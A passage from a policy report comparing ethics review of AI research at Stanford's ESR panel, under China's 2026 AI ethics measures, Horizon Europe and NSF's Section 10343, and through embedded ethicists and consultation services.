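Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year using the panel's records, a survey and interviews. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The survey and interviews covered only the seed grants.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that had to respond to the panel | 6 of 6 large grants; 10 of 35 seed grants | ESR records |
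| Seed projects in which panelists raised a new issue | 26 of 35 | Analysis of statements and comments |
| Researchers who felt the ESR had influenced their project's design | 58% | Survey, with answers from 23 of 35 projects |
| Researchers willing to submit to the ESR again | 100% | Same survey |
| Researchers who named a concrete change | 4 of 16 | Interviews about 15 projects |

*Ethics and society review*, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in December 2021, reports the same two survey results and adds 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges that allow for chance variation in a small sample. The interval is 37% to 77% for the share of researchers who felt an influence on their design, and 87% to 100% for the share willing to return.

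No whole number of answers out of 23 gives 58%, but 15 out of 26 does, and the confidence intervals also fit 26 answers. Some projects probably supplied more than one response, so the percentages count individual researchers rather than projects. Two members of the same team are likely to have similar opinions, which makes the result even less certain.

All the researchers surveyed said they were willing to go through the ESR again, but 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel said they would do so only if it was compulsory. All those who had responded said they would return voluntarily. The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper, reports this last result for all 16 projects that had to respond, but the survey did not cover large grants, which funded six of those projects.

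### What changed in the projects

In interviews, four researchers could point to something concrete they had changed because of the review. An engineer working on well-being in buildings said the panel's strong reaction might lead the team to make privacy its main research question. A second researcher changed how the team worked with local experts, and a third changed the project's approach to privacy and dual use.

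Six more thought the ESR had affected or would affect their plans, but their projects were too early for them to name a change. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher might have acted on the panel's advice about data collection but had already collected the data, which supports the designers' case for early review.

Some of the benefit came before panelists read the researchers' statements. One engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself by overlooking obvious harms. A psychologist said the statement had prompted a conversation with a co-investigator about ethical implications of AI that were unfamiliar to the psychologist. A funder could get part of this benefit by requiring a statement that outsiders will read, even without a long exchange afterwards.

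The panel raised new problems more often than it suggested solutions. It raised issues that researchers had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that passed without a response. But panelists offered specific mitigation strategies for only six projects, referred researchers to particular earlier work for four, and suggested a collaborator for two. Several interviewees wanted more help of this kind. One medical researcher said the ESR had not helped with the difficult part, which was judging how important an ethical concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it.

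Panelists could also be wrong about a field they did not know. They asked one team how it would share its findings on sea level with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers replied that living near an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level change more, and the panelists accepted this. The team appreciated dealing with people who could drop a question, rather than filling in a form that required an answer. A researcher on another project, however, felt that the last round of questions was busy work that would not change the design.

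### How much the evaluation can prove

The study has no measurements of the researchers' attitudes or habits before the ESR, and no comparison group that received grants without it. Some of the four concrete changes might have happened anyway as the projects developed. A few participants said they had applied because of the ethics review, so the sample may have been unusually sympathetic to it, and researchers who found the process pointless may have been less likely to answer the survey. People from outside the ESR and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which should have made criticism easier, but the people who designed the procedure also wrote the evaluation.

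The survey measured opinions about the process, not harm to society. The question that came closest to measuring an outcome was about reputation, and 73% of respondents agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. But a project can avoid criticism because it has become safer or because its researchers have learned to describe it better.

Stanford is also a wealthy university that could assemble experts from nine departments and make an AI institute's grants conditional on their review. The results are reasonable evidence that researchers there tolerated a short review and that many found it useful. They are much weaker evidence that the review made AI research safer, and they don't show what would happen at a university with fewer experts or a less willing funder.

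A better test would have assessors compare proposals from before and after review without knowing which was which. It would also check, a year or two later, whether researchers had kept their commitments. Bernstein and colleagues planned to do part of this by asking for an update on the ESR statement in each team's annual report to the funder, HAI. HAI's recent calls for seed proposals require a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but do not mention ESR commitments. HAI may check them in some other way. If it does not, a team can make commitments to get the money and then fail to keep them without consequence.

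### Is it a problem that every project passed?

The ESR eventually recommended all 41 first-year proposals. The panel may simply approve whatever it receives, after some discussion. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that if the panel is too gentle, the review can become "ethicswashing", a way of looking responsible without changing anything.

The ESR's designers reply that refusing projects was never the main aim. Its instructions describe its role as "a coach, not a reviewer", and Levi calls it more collaborative than a compliance procedure. On this view, a high pass rate can be a sign of success, because teams have improved their plans until the panel could support them. Ordinary ethics committees also rarely reject a study outright. Even if the panel refuses no projects, the threat of delayed funding may give researchers a reason to answer its questions.

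At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects rather than only coach the teams, and panelists disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection. The designers found that academics naturally behaved like reviewers, looking for faults instead of helping to fix them. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, 11 agreed to some extent that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them strongly preferred that it first give the team a chance to improve.

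The doubts came mainly from engineers. One feared that funding decisions would turn into a weighted score of scientific merit and social benefit. Another argued that a worrying technology may be all the more important to study. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the ESR deserved, because an ethics committee gets into trouble if it approves too many harmful experiments, while the ESR would face no comparable consequences.

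The pass rate cannot show whether a panel is coaching teams well or approving proposals without scrutiny, because either could result in every project passing. The strength of the teams' commitments is more informative, and it varies. Coaching seems well suited to a small project with an ordinary problem, such as a dataset that leaves out poorer people, because the remedy is clear and the team usually wants a model that works for everyone. It is less convincing when the available safeguards are much weaker than the risk, as with the stress sensor. Then the panel must be willing to say that better advice will not make the project acceptable.

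According to Stanford HAI's letter, if feasible safeguards are insufficient, the ESR panel explains to the team why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and then informs the funder. The letter gives no number of projects that ended this way, so it is unclear whether the panel has ever taken this last step.

### The programme since its first year

By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, representing over $67 million in funding for AI-related research. These totals show that HAI kept the procedure after its pilot, but they don't measure how many projects changed.

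The ESR's staff also classify the risks in each proposal and in the panel's comments. In the 2024 figures, bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. Erosion of privacy came up in 45%, errors by the tool or model in 34%, the exclusion of affected communities from design and use in 26%, and mistakes by users in 23%.

Misuse seems to have become a more common concern. In the first year, researchers raised dual use in 10 of the 35 seed projects and panelists raised it in eight, so it came up in at most 51% of them. Generative AI may explain the increase, since it gives malicious users more tools. But the ESR's instructions now list dual use among the common risks for applicants to consider, and people tend to mention risks they see listed on a form. The staff may also have changed how they classify risks, and the later figure covers more than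 the first year's seed grants.

HAI's seed competition still included the review in 2025 and 2026. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* required applicants for about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each to submit a one-page ESR statement, and HAI announced its decisions on 10 December 2025. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* kept the requirement, with proposals due on 18 August 2026 and decisions expected in November.

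Both calls include the ESR's recommendation in a list of seven selection criteria, alongside novelty and intellectual merit. Neither mentions withholding money until a team has completed the review. The calls may simply describe the original procedure briefly. But if HAI now weighs the recommendation against a project's other qualities, the ESR has moved closer to the combined score that the engineer feared, and a brilliant proposal could make up for a poor answer to the panel.

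It is less clear whether the large grants depend on the ESR. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* offers teams up to $500,000 in the first year and as much as $2 million more over the following two. The call lists risks and payoffs among the topics for the initial letter but does not mention the ESR. Full proposals have separate requirements, which may include an ESR statement. This matters because every large project in the ESR's first year had to respond to the panel, compared with fewer than a third of the small ones.

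### Has anyone copied it?

The Stanford Daily reports that Stanford's ESR panel received requests to review projects outside the formal grant process, and that its organisers had begun to expand the ESR to other areas of engineering and technology. One organiser, Quinn Waeiss, also introduced a mock ESR into a course on designing AI, where students could practise thinking about the social consequences of their own work.

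The designers wanted other institutions to adopt the procedure too. They offered their materials for download and reported that some companies were interested in creating something similar. A company has no grant competition of this kind, but Bernstein and colleagues suggested that it could make other resources conditional on review, such as permission to hire an intern or a permanent employee. A manager who needs staff would then have the same reason to cooperate as a professor who needs a grant. However, the designers do not name in their reports any company or other university that withholds resources until a similar panel has finished its work.

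Universities outside the United States may have less need for a separate panel. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), an article in *Science*, compares the rules for biomedical ethics committees in 22 countries. Eight countries require committees to consider the implications of research for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. A university in one of the other 21 might be able to give this work to an existing committee. However, the survey covers biomedical research, and a computing project without human participants might never reach that committee.

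## What happens when the law or a public funder requires review?

A Stanford researcher can avoid the ESR by finding another source of money. A national rule can prevent this because it applies no matter who funds the research. China has adopted such a rule for AI research. The European Union instead makes ethics review a condition of its research funding, and the US Congress has told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, to have grant applicants address harm to society.

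### China's general rules

China began with rules for all of science, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect in December 2023. They require review of research on people and laboratory animals, and of other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. On paper, this closes the gap that leaves most AI research unreviewed by American and British committees.

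Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work. An organisation in a field such as medicine or AI must have a review committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, a term the rules do not define. The committee needs at least seven members, including scientists from the relevant field, specialists in ethics and law, people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision for it to pass.

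Seven kinds of research also need approval from a panel of outside experts. Four concern biology or brain implants, such as changes to the genes of human embryos. The other three concern AI and became the high-risk list in the 2026 measures.

### Who must form an AI ethics committee?

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026) dates the AI measures to 20 March 2026. The industry ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) lists the ten departments that issued the measures, including the ministries of education and science, the central bank and the internet regulator. The measures add detail to the general rules of 2023, which still apply to anything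 the AI measures do not cover.

China's new measures on AI ethics review require an AI ethics committee to include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It is less clear which organisations must have a committee, but the duty seems more likely to cover only those doing sensitive research. The relevant article of the measures requires committees in line with the 2023 rules, which limit the duty to such research. The measures also provide for organisations that have no committee, which would be odd if every organisation had to have one. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial English translation, describes the duty more broadly, as covering every university, research institution and company that develops AI.

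An organisation that has no committee to review its projects, or whose committee cannot review them adequately, can send them to a service centre. Provincial authorities and ministries may set up these centres within existing organisations. A centre must employ full-time staff who are competent to review AI projects, and can also offer training and advice. This could help a small university that has no AI specialist available for reviews.

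A centre may not carry out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project. The measures do not similarly bar a centre from advising a team and then reviewing its project. A centre that earns fees from both might find it awkward to reject a plan it helped write.

### What applicants submit and what reviewers consider

The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The person in charge of such a project must apply to the committee. Under the 2023 rules, researchers first assess the risks of their own project, using a method their committee drew up, and apply if the project falls within the scope of review. As in Zurich, a team that sees no problem in its own work may therefore never apply for review, but in China a team that wrongly skips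 review has broken a national rule.

Applicants describe their algorithms, data, tests, intended products and likely users. They add a risk assessment, a plan for preventing harm and responding to emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. They also name their sources of funding, so a committee would at least know if a company was paying for part of the work.

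Reviewers then consider well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under well-being, they ask whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable relative to its benefits. Chinese committees are thus supposed to weigh the kind of wider effect that American committees should not consider under the Common Rule.

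The criteria for controllability come closest to an alignment review. Reviewers check whether the system works reliably in open environments, in extreme situations and under interference. They also check whether users can control and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. Under accountability, they check for logs that cover the data, the algorithms and the running system.

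In the hypothetical agent project, these criteria would justify requiring a reliable way to stop the agent and a record of every command it runs. A good committee might also ask what the agent's reward encourages. But the measures do not require a test for unintended goals or dangerous capabilities. An agent that obeys its user perfectly could meet the controllability criterion and still help that user break into a network.

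The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), a draft published for comment in August, would have required applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" as well as those of intended use. The final text mentions only risks from the expected application. A committee can still raise misuse when it weighs a project's risks and benefits, but applicants have no explicit duty to consider it first.

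### Four procedures

The committee or service centre chooses a procedure based on how likely and severe the risks are and how urgent the work is. Projects on the high-risk list go through an additional stage.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects that need review | A meeting of at least five members, with the required mix of expertise | 30 days after acceptance, longer in complex cases |
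| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life; small changes to an approved plan; follow-up of a project without major changes | Two or more members chosen by the chair | 30 days after acceptance |
| Expert re-examination | Projects on the high-risk list, after they pass the first review | A panel organised by a ministry or provincial authority | A further 30 days |
| Emergency | Public emergencies and other urgent situations | The committee or service centre, with outside advisers if necessary | 72 hours; 36 hours for the first review of a high-risk project |

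Under the general procedure, the committee can approve a project, refuse it or require a revised plan that it will review again. Geopolitechs translates the last option as approval with modifications, which the 2023 rules also allowed, but the Chinese text requires a new review after the changes. The second review makes it harder for researchers to accept a condition and then ignore it. A team has three working days to appeal a decision, but the appeal goes to the same committee that made it.

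The simplified procedure saves time on harmless projects. As a safeguard, a project goes to a full meeting if any reviewer objects, has doubts or disagrees with the others. Much still depends on how readily committees classify risks as ordinary, and busy committees have a reason to do so often.

Expert re-examination applies to research and development of:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
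- models, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

Universities that belong to central government bodies apply directly to the responsible ministry, while most others apply to their province. Under the 2023 rules, the panel has at least five leading experts in the field as well as specialists in ethics and law, and no member of the committee that did the first review may join. Two-thirds of the whole panel must approve. The original committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

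A project can skip this stage if it already falls under China's registration, filing or approval rules for generative AI services, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules include ethical requirements. The industry ministry's explanation, 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. A university prototype not offered to the public is less likely to qualify than a company's chatbot, so in a partnership the university may face the stricter procedure.

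Partners can also recognise each other's reviews. This would spare them the repeated reviews under different standards that the Ada Lovelace Institute found in Britain. It could also let either partner rely on a lenient committee at the other, because the measures do not specify which partner should do the review.

### After approval

Review continues after approval. Researchers must report changes in risk, and committees normally check approved projects at least once every 12 months, or every six months for those on the high-risk list. Committees can also suspend or end a project. This goes well beyond the Zurich rules, under which a favourable opinion could last up to four years. But an AI agent can change a great deal in six months of training, and with yearly checks a committee would learn of a new behaviour early only if the team reported it.

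Under the 2023 rules, organisations register their committees and approved high-risk projects on a national platform and file annual reports by 31 March. These records could eventually show how often committees refuse or change projects. The reporting requirement could also encourage universities to produce tidy paperwork, because officials can check a report much more easily than the quality of a discussion.

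The AI measures contain no penalties of their own, as SESEC points out, so authorities punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Under the 2023 rules, violations include starting work without approval, going beyond the approved plan and forging review documents. The researchers' own organisation investigates first, and a higher authority steps in if the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion. A university is therefore the first to investigate a scandal that may damage its own reputation, much as in the Zurich case.

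### Values besides safety

Some of the values in the Chinese measures would appeal to reviewers almost anywhere, including at Stanford. Committees must look for discrimination and for "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs links to the treatment of ride-hailing drivers and food couriers.

Other provisions in China's review rules serve the state more directly. Public order is one of the grounds for review, and the high-risk list covers systems that can influence public opinion, whether or not they deceive anyone. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft and wrote in its introduction that the purpose of review is to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". This is CSET's interpretation and not wording from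 the articles, but it is reasonable given who organises the expert panels and what the high-risk list contains.

In China, a team that built persuasive accounts for an online forum, as in the Zurich experiment, would probably need expert re-examination because its system could influence public opinion. The panel might well protect the forum's users by stopping the study. But a system that helped citizens organise a petition would go through the same procedure, and a government-convened panel would decide whether it was acceptable.

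Under the 2023 rules, the panel must also judge whether the committee's assessment was reasonable given the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. Reviewers could use this provision to avoid excessive caution, or to excuse a risky project in a field the government wants to advance.

### What Chinese universities have done so far

In an early example, the Suzhou research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a charter for its ethics committee on 17 April 2026 (中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院, 2026). Research and teaching projects that raise questions of AI ethics must have the committee's approval before they start, and the institute may punish people who go ahead without it. No administrator can authorise a project that the committee has not approved.

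The charter gives the committee the power to stop researchers, but the institute keeps considerable power over the committee. A joint meeting of Party and administrative leaders must approve candidates for membership before the university's own ethics committee confirms them. The same meeting decides whether to remove members, including on the broad ground that they are no longer suitable. The committee's office belongs to the research department, which could make it harder for the committee to block a prestigious project.

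The charter, which the leaders had approved in January, refers to the 2023 rules but not to the new AI measures. It requires members with relevant scientific, ethical and legal backgrounds, but not specifically anyone who knows AI. It is good evidence of how one institute applied the general rules, but only weak evidence of how universities will apply the newer ones.

Fudan University in Shanghai has tried to automate part of ethics review. *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (Fudan University, 2026) describes an AI system that checks whether documents are complete, identifies risks, matches them to rules and drafts a review report. The university's research office and a medical AI centre led by one of its hospitals are testing it. Its developers have adjusted it for basic research and medical AI, and intend it to assist committees rather than replace them. They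 report no figures on the risks it misses or on whether committees make better decisions with it.

Such a system could help an overworked committee notice when a data plan is missing. It could also make it easier to treat review as a formality. If applicants also used a tool like EthicAlly, a project could pass with very little human thought from either the applicants or the committee.

*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026) reports a survey of 313 Chinese organisations engaged in innovation, conducted before the new measures. The survey found progress but also incomplete rules, ineffective review, a lack of regular training and poor monitoring of risks. Companies especially needed to improve. The survey covers science and technology in general, so it does not show whether AI committees do better or worse.

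赵 (2025), a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, is more critical. He argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that review in China often becomes a formality. He attributes this to confusion about what AI ethics review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague. He would make review committees compulsory only for sensitive research and use their conclusions alongside security assessments. This would reduce the number of reviews but might let committees spend more time on each. His article is a legal argument and does not measure how often review becomes a formality.

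The government is still building much of the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in provinces with national AI innovation zones. The programme's tasks include writing provincial rules, guiding organisations setting up committees, and exploring how to establish service centres. A university that expects to send its projects to a centre may therefore have to wait for one to open.

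### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, reviews the ethics of projects that apply for its grants. Article 19 of the programme's regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/695, sets out the steps. Applicants complete a self-assessment that identifies foreseeable ethical issues in the project's aims, methods and likely impact. The European Commission or another funding body, helped by ethics experts, screens proposals for complex or serious issues, and those that raise them go to a fuller ethics assessment.

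The self-assessment form has a section on AI, where applicants state whether the system could stigmatise or discriminate against people and whether it will interact with, replace or influence human decisions. They also consider any use in weapons and any harm to society or the environment, including harm from plausible unintended uses. A separate security section of the application covers the possible misuse of results.

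These questions apply even when a project has no human participants, so they can bring in projects that an American committee would never see. They are also so broad that an applicant can answer yes because a chatbot influences somebody's choice of restaurant. The experts then have to separate that project from one that could influence an election. If they do this badly, the form will create a lot of paperwork and provide little protection.

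The experts can attach requirements to a grant, such as an independent ethics adviser or a plan for testing bias. Before starting the relevant activity, researchers must also obtain any approvals that national law or local committees require. The Commission or funding body can carry out ethics checks during the project. If the project proves ethically unacceptable, the regulation requires the funder to reject or terminate it.

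This sanction is stronger than any Stanford's advisory panel can impose. But the EU's review, like the ESR, covers only the work in the grant. A careful panel would ask where that work ends and company-funded work begins, but it has no authority over the rest of the laboratory.

### Section 10343 in the United States

The US Congress took a similar approach in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. Section 10343 gave NSF 24 months to revise its proposal instructions so that applicants would include ethical and societal considerations where applicable. Applicants could describe foreseeable risks to society, including significant harm from technologies that the research might make possible, and explain how they would reduce those risks.

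Under the section, NSF's director evaluates these considerations with any relevant advice from the scientists who review the proposal. Congress required applicants to address the subject but let the director decide how much their answers should affect funding decisions.

NSF asked the public for advice in 2024. The Stanford group's reply, *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, is dated 22 November, three months after the 24-month period ended. In it, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw on five years of experience with the ESR to argue that NSF should include reflection on ethics and society in its grantmaking.

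The proposal would correct an imbalance in NSF's merit review, in which outside scientists assess applications. Reviewers consider a project's intellectual merit and its broader impacts, but NSF uses "broader impacts" to mean benefits to society. An applicant can earn credit for a school outreach programme without mentioning that the project's software might help criminals. Adding a question about harm would cost little, since NSF already has the forms and the reviewers.

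NSF would probably find it harder to hold conversations with researchers as the ESR does, because it receives tens of thousands of proposals a year. It could follow HAI in reviewing only the projects it already wants to fund, and discuss only the most worrying ones with the researchers. Without some follow-up like this, applicants would soon learn to write a standard paragraph about responsible use.

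In practice, Section 10343 takes effect only through NSF's application instructions and how its staff apply them. Unless those instructions require a statement on harm, an applicant can follow NSF's procedures without ever considering harm. Even if they do require one, Section 10343 would cover only research that NSF funds. Federal rules on dual-use biological research, discussed later in this report, are separate.

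### The agent project under each system

Suppose universities in China, the EU and the United States each proposed the hypothetical agent project, with a public grant, a company sponsor and no human participants.

| Route | What would trigger review | What reviewers could do | How the project could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI measures | The team recognises an ethical risk, or the agent is on the high-risk list | Require changes, refuse approval, or suspend the work later | The team decides the risks are too small to apply |
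| Horizon Europe | An application for an EU grant | Add conditions, refuse the grant or end it | The team does the risky work with company money |
| NSF under section 10343 | An NSF application, if the instructions require a statement on harm | Take the risks into account in the funding decision | The team uses other funding, or leaves out a risk nobody notices |

The Chinese team would have to decide whether a tool that repairs fictitious networks poses an ethical risk. It could plausibly decide that the tool doesn't and start work without review. If the team applied for review, the committee could require containment during training and a way for users to interrupt the agent. The Chinese word for "safety" on the high-risk list also means "security", so the committee might classify a highly autonomous network agent as high-risk and send it to the expert panel. That is less likely for an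 agent that works on an ordinary office network than for one that works on a hospital's.

The European team would be more likely to mention misuse, because its application covers plausible alternative uses and the misuse of results. The experts could make the grant conditional on testing the agent's ability to attack networks before the team releases the weights. But if the team put the training in the EU project and left the release to the company, the condition would also have to cover the company's plans.

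The American team might describe only how the agent would save companies time and money. If NSF required a statement on harm, a reviewer with experience in network security could object to the release. The agency could then refuse the grant or demand a safer plan, but the company might pay for the whole project.

China's system has the widest reach because a team cannot avoid it by changing sponsors. This is valuable for expensive AI research, much of which companies can fund themselves. But the system's reach depends on researchers' own assessments, and the available evidence on Chinese ethics review suggests that many committees are not ready for the work.

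Wide coverage also makes political control more serious. An American or European researcher who disagrees with a funder's values can look for another funder, while a Chinese researcher whose project is refused has no lawful way to continue it unchanged. A country could keep wide coverage and reduce this danger by defining harms narrowly, publishing the reasons for refusals and allowing appeals to a body that neither the university nor the government controls. The Chinese measures allow appeals only to the committee or centre that made the decision.

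## What do ethicists in the research team, consultation services and conference reviewers add?

Universities can bring ethical advice into AI research without a law, a grant condition or an approval board. A team can include an ethicist, researchers can ask a consultation service for help, and conference reviewers can object to a submitted paper. An ethicist in the team can influence a project earliest but usually cannot stop it, while a conference can reject a paper only after the research is over.

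### How an ethicist joins a team

Ethicists, social scientists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have developed an approach called embedded ethics. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) describes it for medical AI. An ethicist works with the developers from planning through design, programming and testing to the product's introduction. Ideally, the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team. One model is Jeantine Lunshof, who worked for years as an ethicist at Harvard's Wyss Institute, attending laboratory meetings, helping to draft research protocols and co-writing papers. If a team cannot afford a dedicated ethicist, one from elsewhere can join its development meetings, in person or online.

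McLennan and colleagues argue that the meetings must be regular, because developers who call an ethicist only when they notice a problem may overlook some problems and gloss over others. They advise the team to settle at the start who will meet, where and how often, and to review the arrangement from time to time. The ethicist needs a basic understanding of machine learning and of the field where people will use the product. The ethicist should also explain which ethical theory each recommendation relies on and why that theory suits the project, which gives the engineers an argument they can dispute.

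*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven health-related embedded ethics projects at TUM since 2019. At the start, the ethicist reads the relevant literature, works out who has an interest in the project and agrees on a role with the team. During development, the ethicist watches colleagues at work, interviews them, runs focus groups with possible users and checks the data for bias, then discusses the findings with the team. At the end, the ethicist examines how the team dealt with the problems and whether its publications report the limits of the results.

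### What changed in the Munich projects

The most detailed account is *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (2024), in which Breuer, Witz and colleagues describe more than four years of work with the developers of GARMI, a humanoid robot for the care of older people. Their group included ethicists, legal scholars and social scientists who study technology. It joined two years after the robotics programme began, when the engineers were working on their first prototype. The group met weekly, held larger meetings every quarter and sat in on the engineers' planning meetings. Two of the programme's roboticists also belonged to the group, and its grant paid for their time.

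The social scientists and ethicists began as observers but came to criticise how the roboticists consulted nurses and nursing students. The roboticists largely wanted to win their acceptance. They showed videos of the laboratory's work, told participants they had nothing to fear and taught them to operate a robot arm. Breuer and colleagues objected that nurses had little chance in these sessions to explain what their work required. The group then organised a workshop in which three roboticists and three nursing experts built Lego models and discussed which values should guide the design of care robots.

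The collaboration also changed the robot itself. The legal scholars raised the question of who would be accountable if it injured someone. Investigators would have to reconstruct the event, so the engineers proposed a data recorder. The focus groups then persuaded the team that people without technical training should be able to understand the recording. The team added a visual display of the incident and limited the amount of data stored. A reviewer with a checklist could have demanded a log, as Chinese committees now should, but would have been less likely to get one that a nurse can read.

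Focus groups with members of the public gave the engineers little they could use, because participants kept turning from the assistance robot to superintelligence and the complete replacement of nurses.

Willem and colleagues give examples from the other projects:

- In research on brain implants, the embedded researchers found that trials needed exit plans, because questions such as the maintenance of the implants remained open.
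- A team building an algorithm for ethical dilemmas in hospitals included patients' quality of life after treatment as well as their life expectancy.
- Tests of models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays showed that the gap in performance between men and women was larger among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage.
- Workshops on a skin disease project led the team to publish a model card, a short description of a model's intended uses and limits, with its paper.

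Some of these contributions have more effect than others. Adding quality of life changes what the algorithm recommends, while a model card only gives later users a warning, which they may not read.

The people who did the embedded work also wrote these accounts and chose the examples. They did not compare their projects with similar ones that had no ethicist, so the teams might have made some of the changes anyway. Still, the data recorder is good evidence that an embedded group can affect a design, because the account explains what each discipline contributed.

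### Disagreements and pay

An embedded ethicist normally has no veto. McLennan and colleagues suggest that the lead developer could make the final decision, as the doctor does in clinical ethics, or that the team could share decisions more equally. They recommend agreeing on a process for disagreements but do not specify one. They also don't want the ethicist to govern the project, because they believe this would prevent open discussion. This is plausible, since engineers may be franker with a colleague than with an inspector, but a lead developer can then proceed despite the ethicist's objection. McLennan and colleagues accept that regulation, certification or other enforcement will sometimes be necessary.

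They do not settle how ethicists should be paid, though they suggest starting with public money for pilot projects at universities. The robot project used one workable arrangement, in which the Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation funded the embedded group separately from the robotics programme and divided the money equally among the participating professors' groups. The ethicists therefore did not depend on the roboticists for their salaries, which probably made it easier for them to criticise the sessions with nurses.

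Involving an ethicist can be expensive. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time position for the whole project, depending on its size. They recognise that many teams cannot afford this, especially in poorer countries, and advise those teams to involve an ethicist in selected phases. Joint work can also take up participants' time. Doctoral students in the robot project found it harder to make time for this work as they neared the end of their degrees, because they still had to prove themselves in their own disciplines.

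Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026), in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, propose making the ethicist more independent. Ideally, a central body or a separate grant would pay the ethicist. If a company pays, a contract should protect the ethicist's independence, for example by providing for a public report that leaves out trade secrets. A company would find it harder to ignore advice that its customers can read. But Moerenhout and colleagues admit that designers could still ignore the advice and claim that their product is ethical because an ethicist was involved.

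They also criticise embedded ethics for recommending, but not requiring, the involvement of users. They imagine Helena, an 81-year-old whose children want to monitor her at home with a camera and a smart pillbox. She refuses, partly because she has not told them about her relationship with a neighbour. An ethicist who talks only to developers may discuss privacy in general and never learn why a particular person needs it. They propose a procedure to address this, but have not yet settled how to measure its success. Ethicists and designers would identify such conflicts, explore solutions with a wide range of users and then build the chosen solutions into the product.

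### Too loyal to object

An ethicist who spends years with a team may come to share its goals, or may depend too much on its goodwill to criticise it. According to Breuer and colleagues, social scientists who had earlier worked in laboratories sometimes ended up producing material for grant reports and helping to commercialise the technology. Some avoided discussing problems openly for fear of damaging their own research.

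Researchers embedded in healthcare organisations face similar pressures. *The role of embedded research in quality improvement*, a review of their experience, mentions that they may hesitate to design studies that might make the host organisation look bad. The host may also have rules that stop them publishing findings it considers harmful. The review does not concern AI, but an ethicist in a company-funded AI laboratory could have the same reasons to keep quiet. One remedy in the review is to agree at the start on the researcher's role and the kinds of study allowed.

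Even an ethicist who speaks freely may focus on details. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, the embedded ethicists of the 4D PICTURE cancer project warn that working so closely with daily research can distract them from more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on healthcare. In the hypothetical agent project, an ethicist might help write careful user instructions for the model without asking whether the group should release it.

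Embedded ethicists are also poor substitutes for outside reviewers. Willem and colleagues found that technical colleagues often wanted embedded ethicists to take over the work of an external ethics board. This would save the team some trouble, but the ethicists would be judging projects they had helped design.

### Advice for those who ask

A consultation service is cheaper than a permanent ethicist because many projects can share it. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) name three examples: the AI ethics advisory board at Northeastern University and the research ethics consultation services at the universities of Pittsburgh and Utah. They suggest that conferences and professional organisations could recruit similar pools of experts to advise authors. They give no figures on how often researchers use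 the three services or change a project afterwards.

Consultation has some advantages over committee review. Researchers can ask for advice on a project without human participants and ask again when the project changes. They may also be more candid with an adviser who cannot stop their work. There seems to be some demand for this kind of help. In *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, a focus group study, developers wanted to learn more about AI ethics and suggested including bioethicists in research teams. But people who join a discussion about ethics may be more interested in it than their colleagues.

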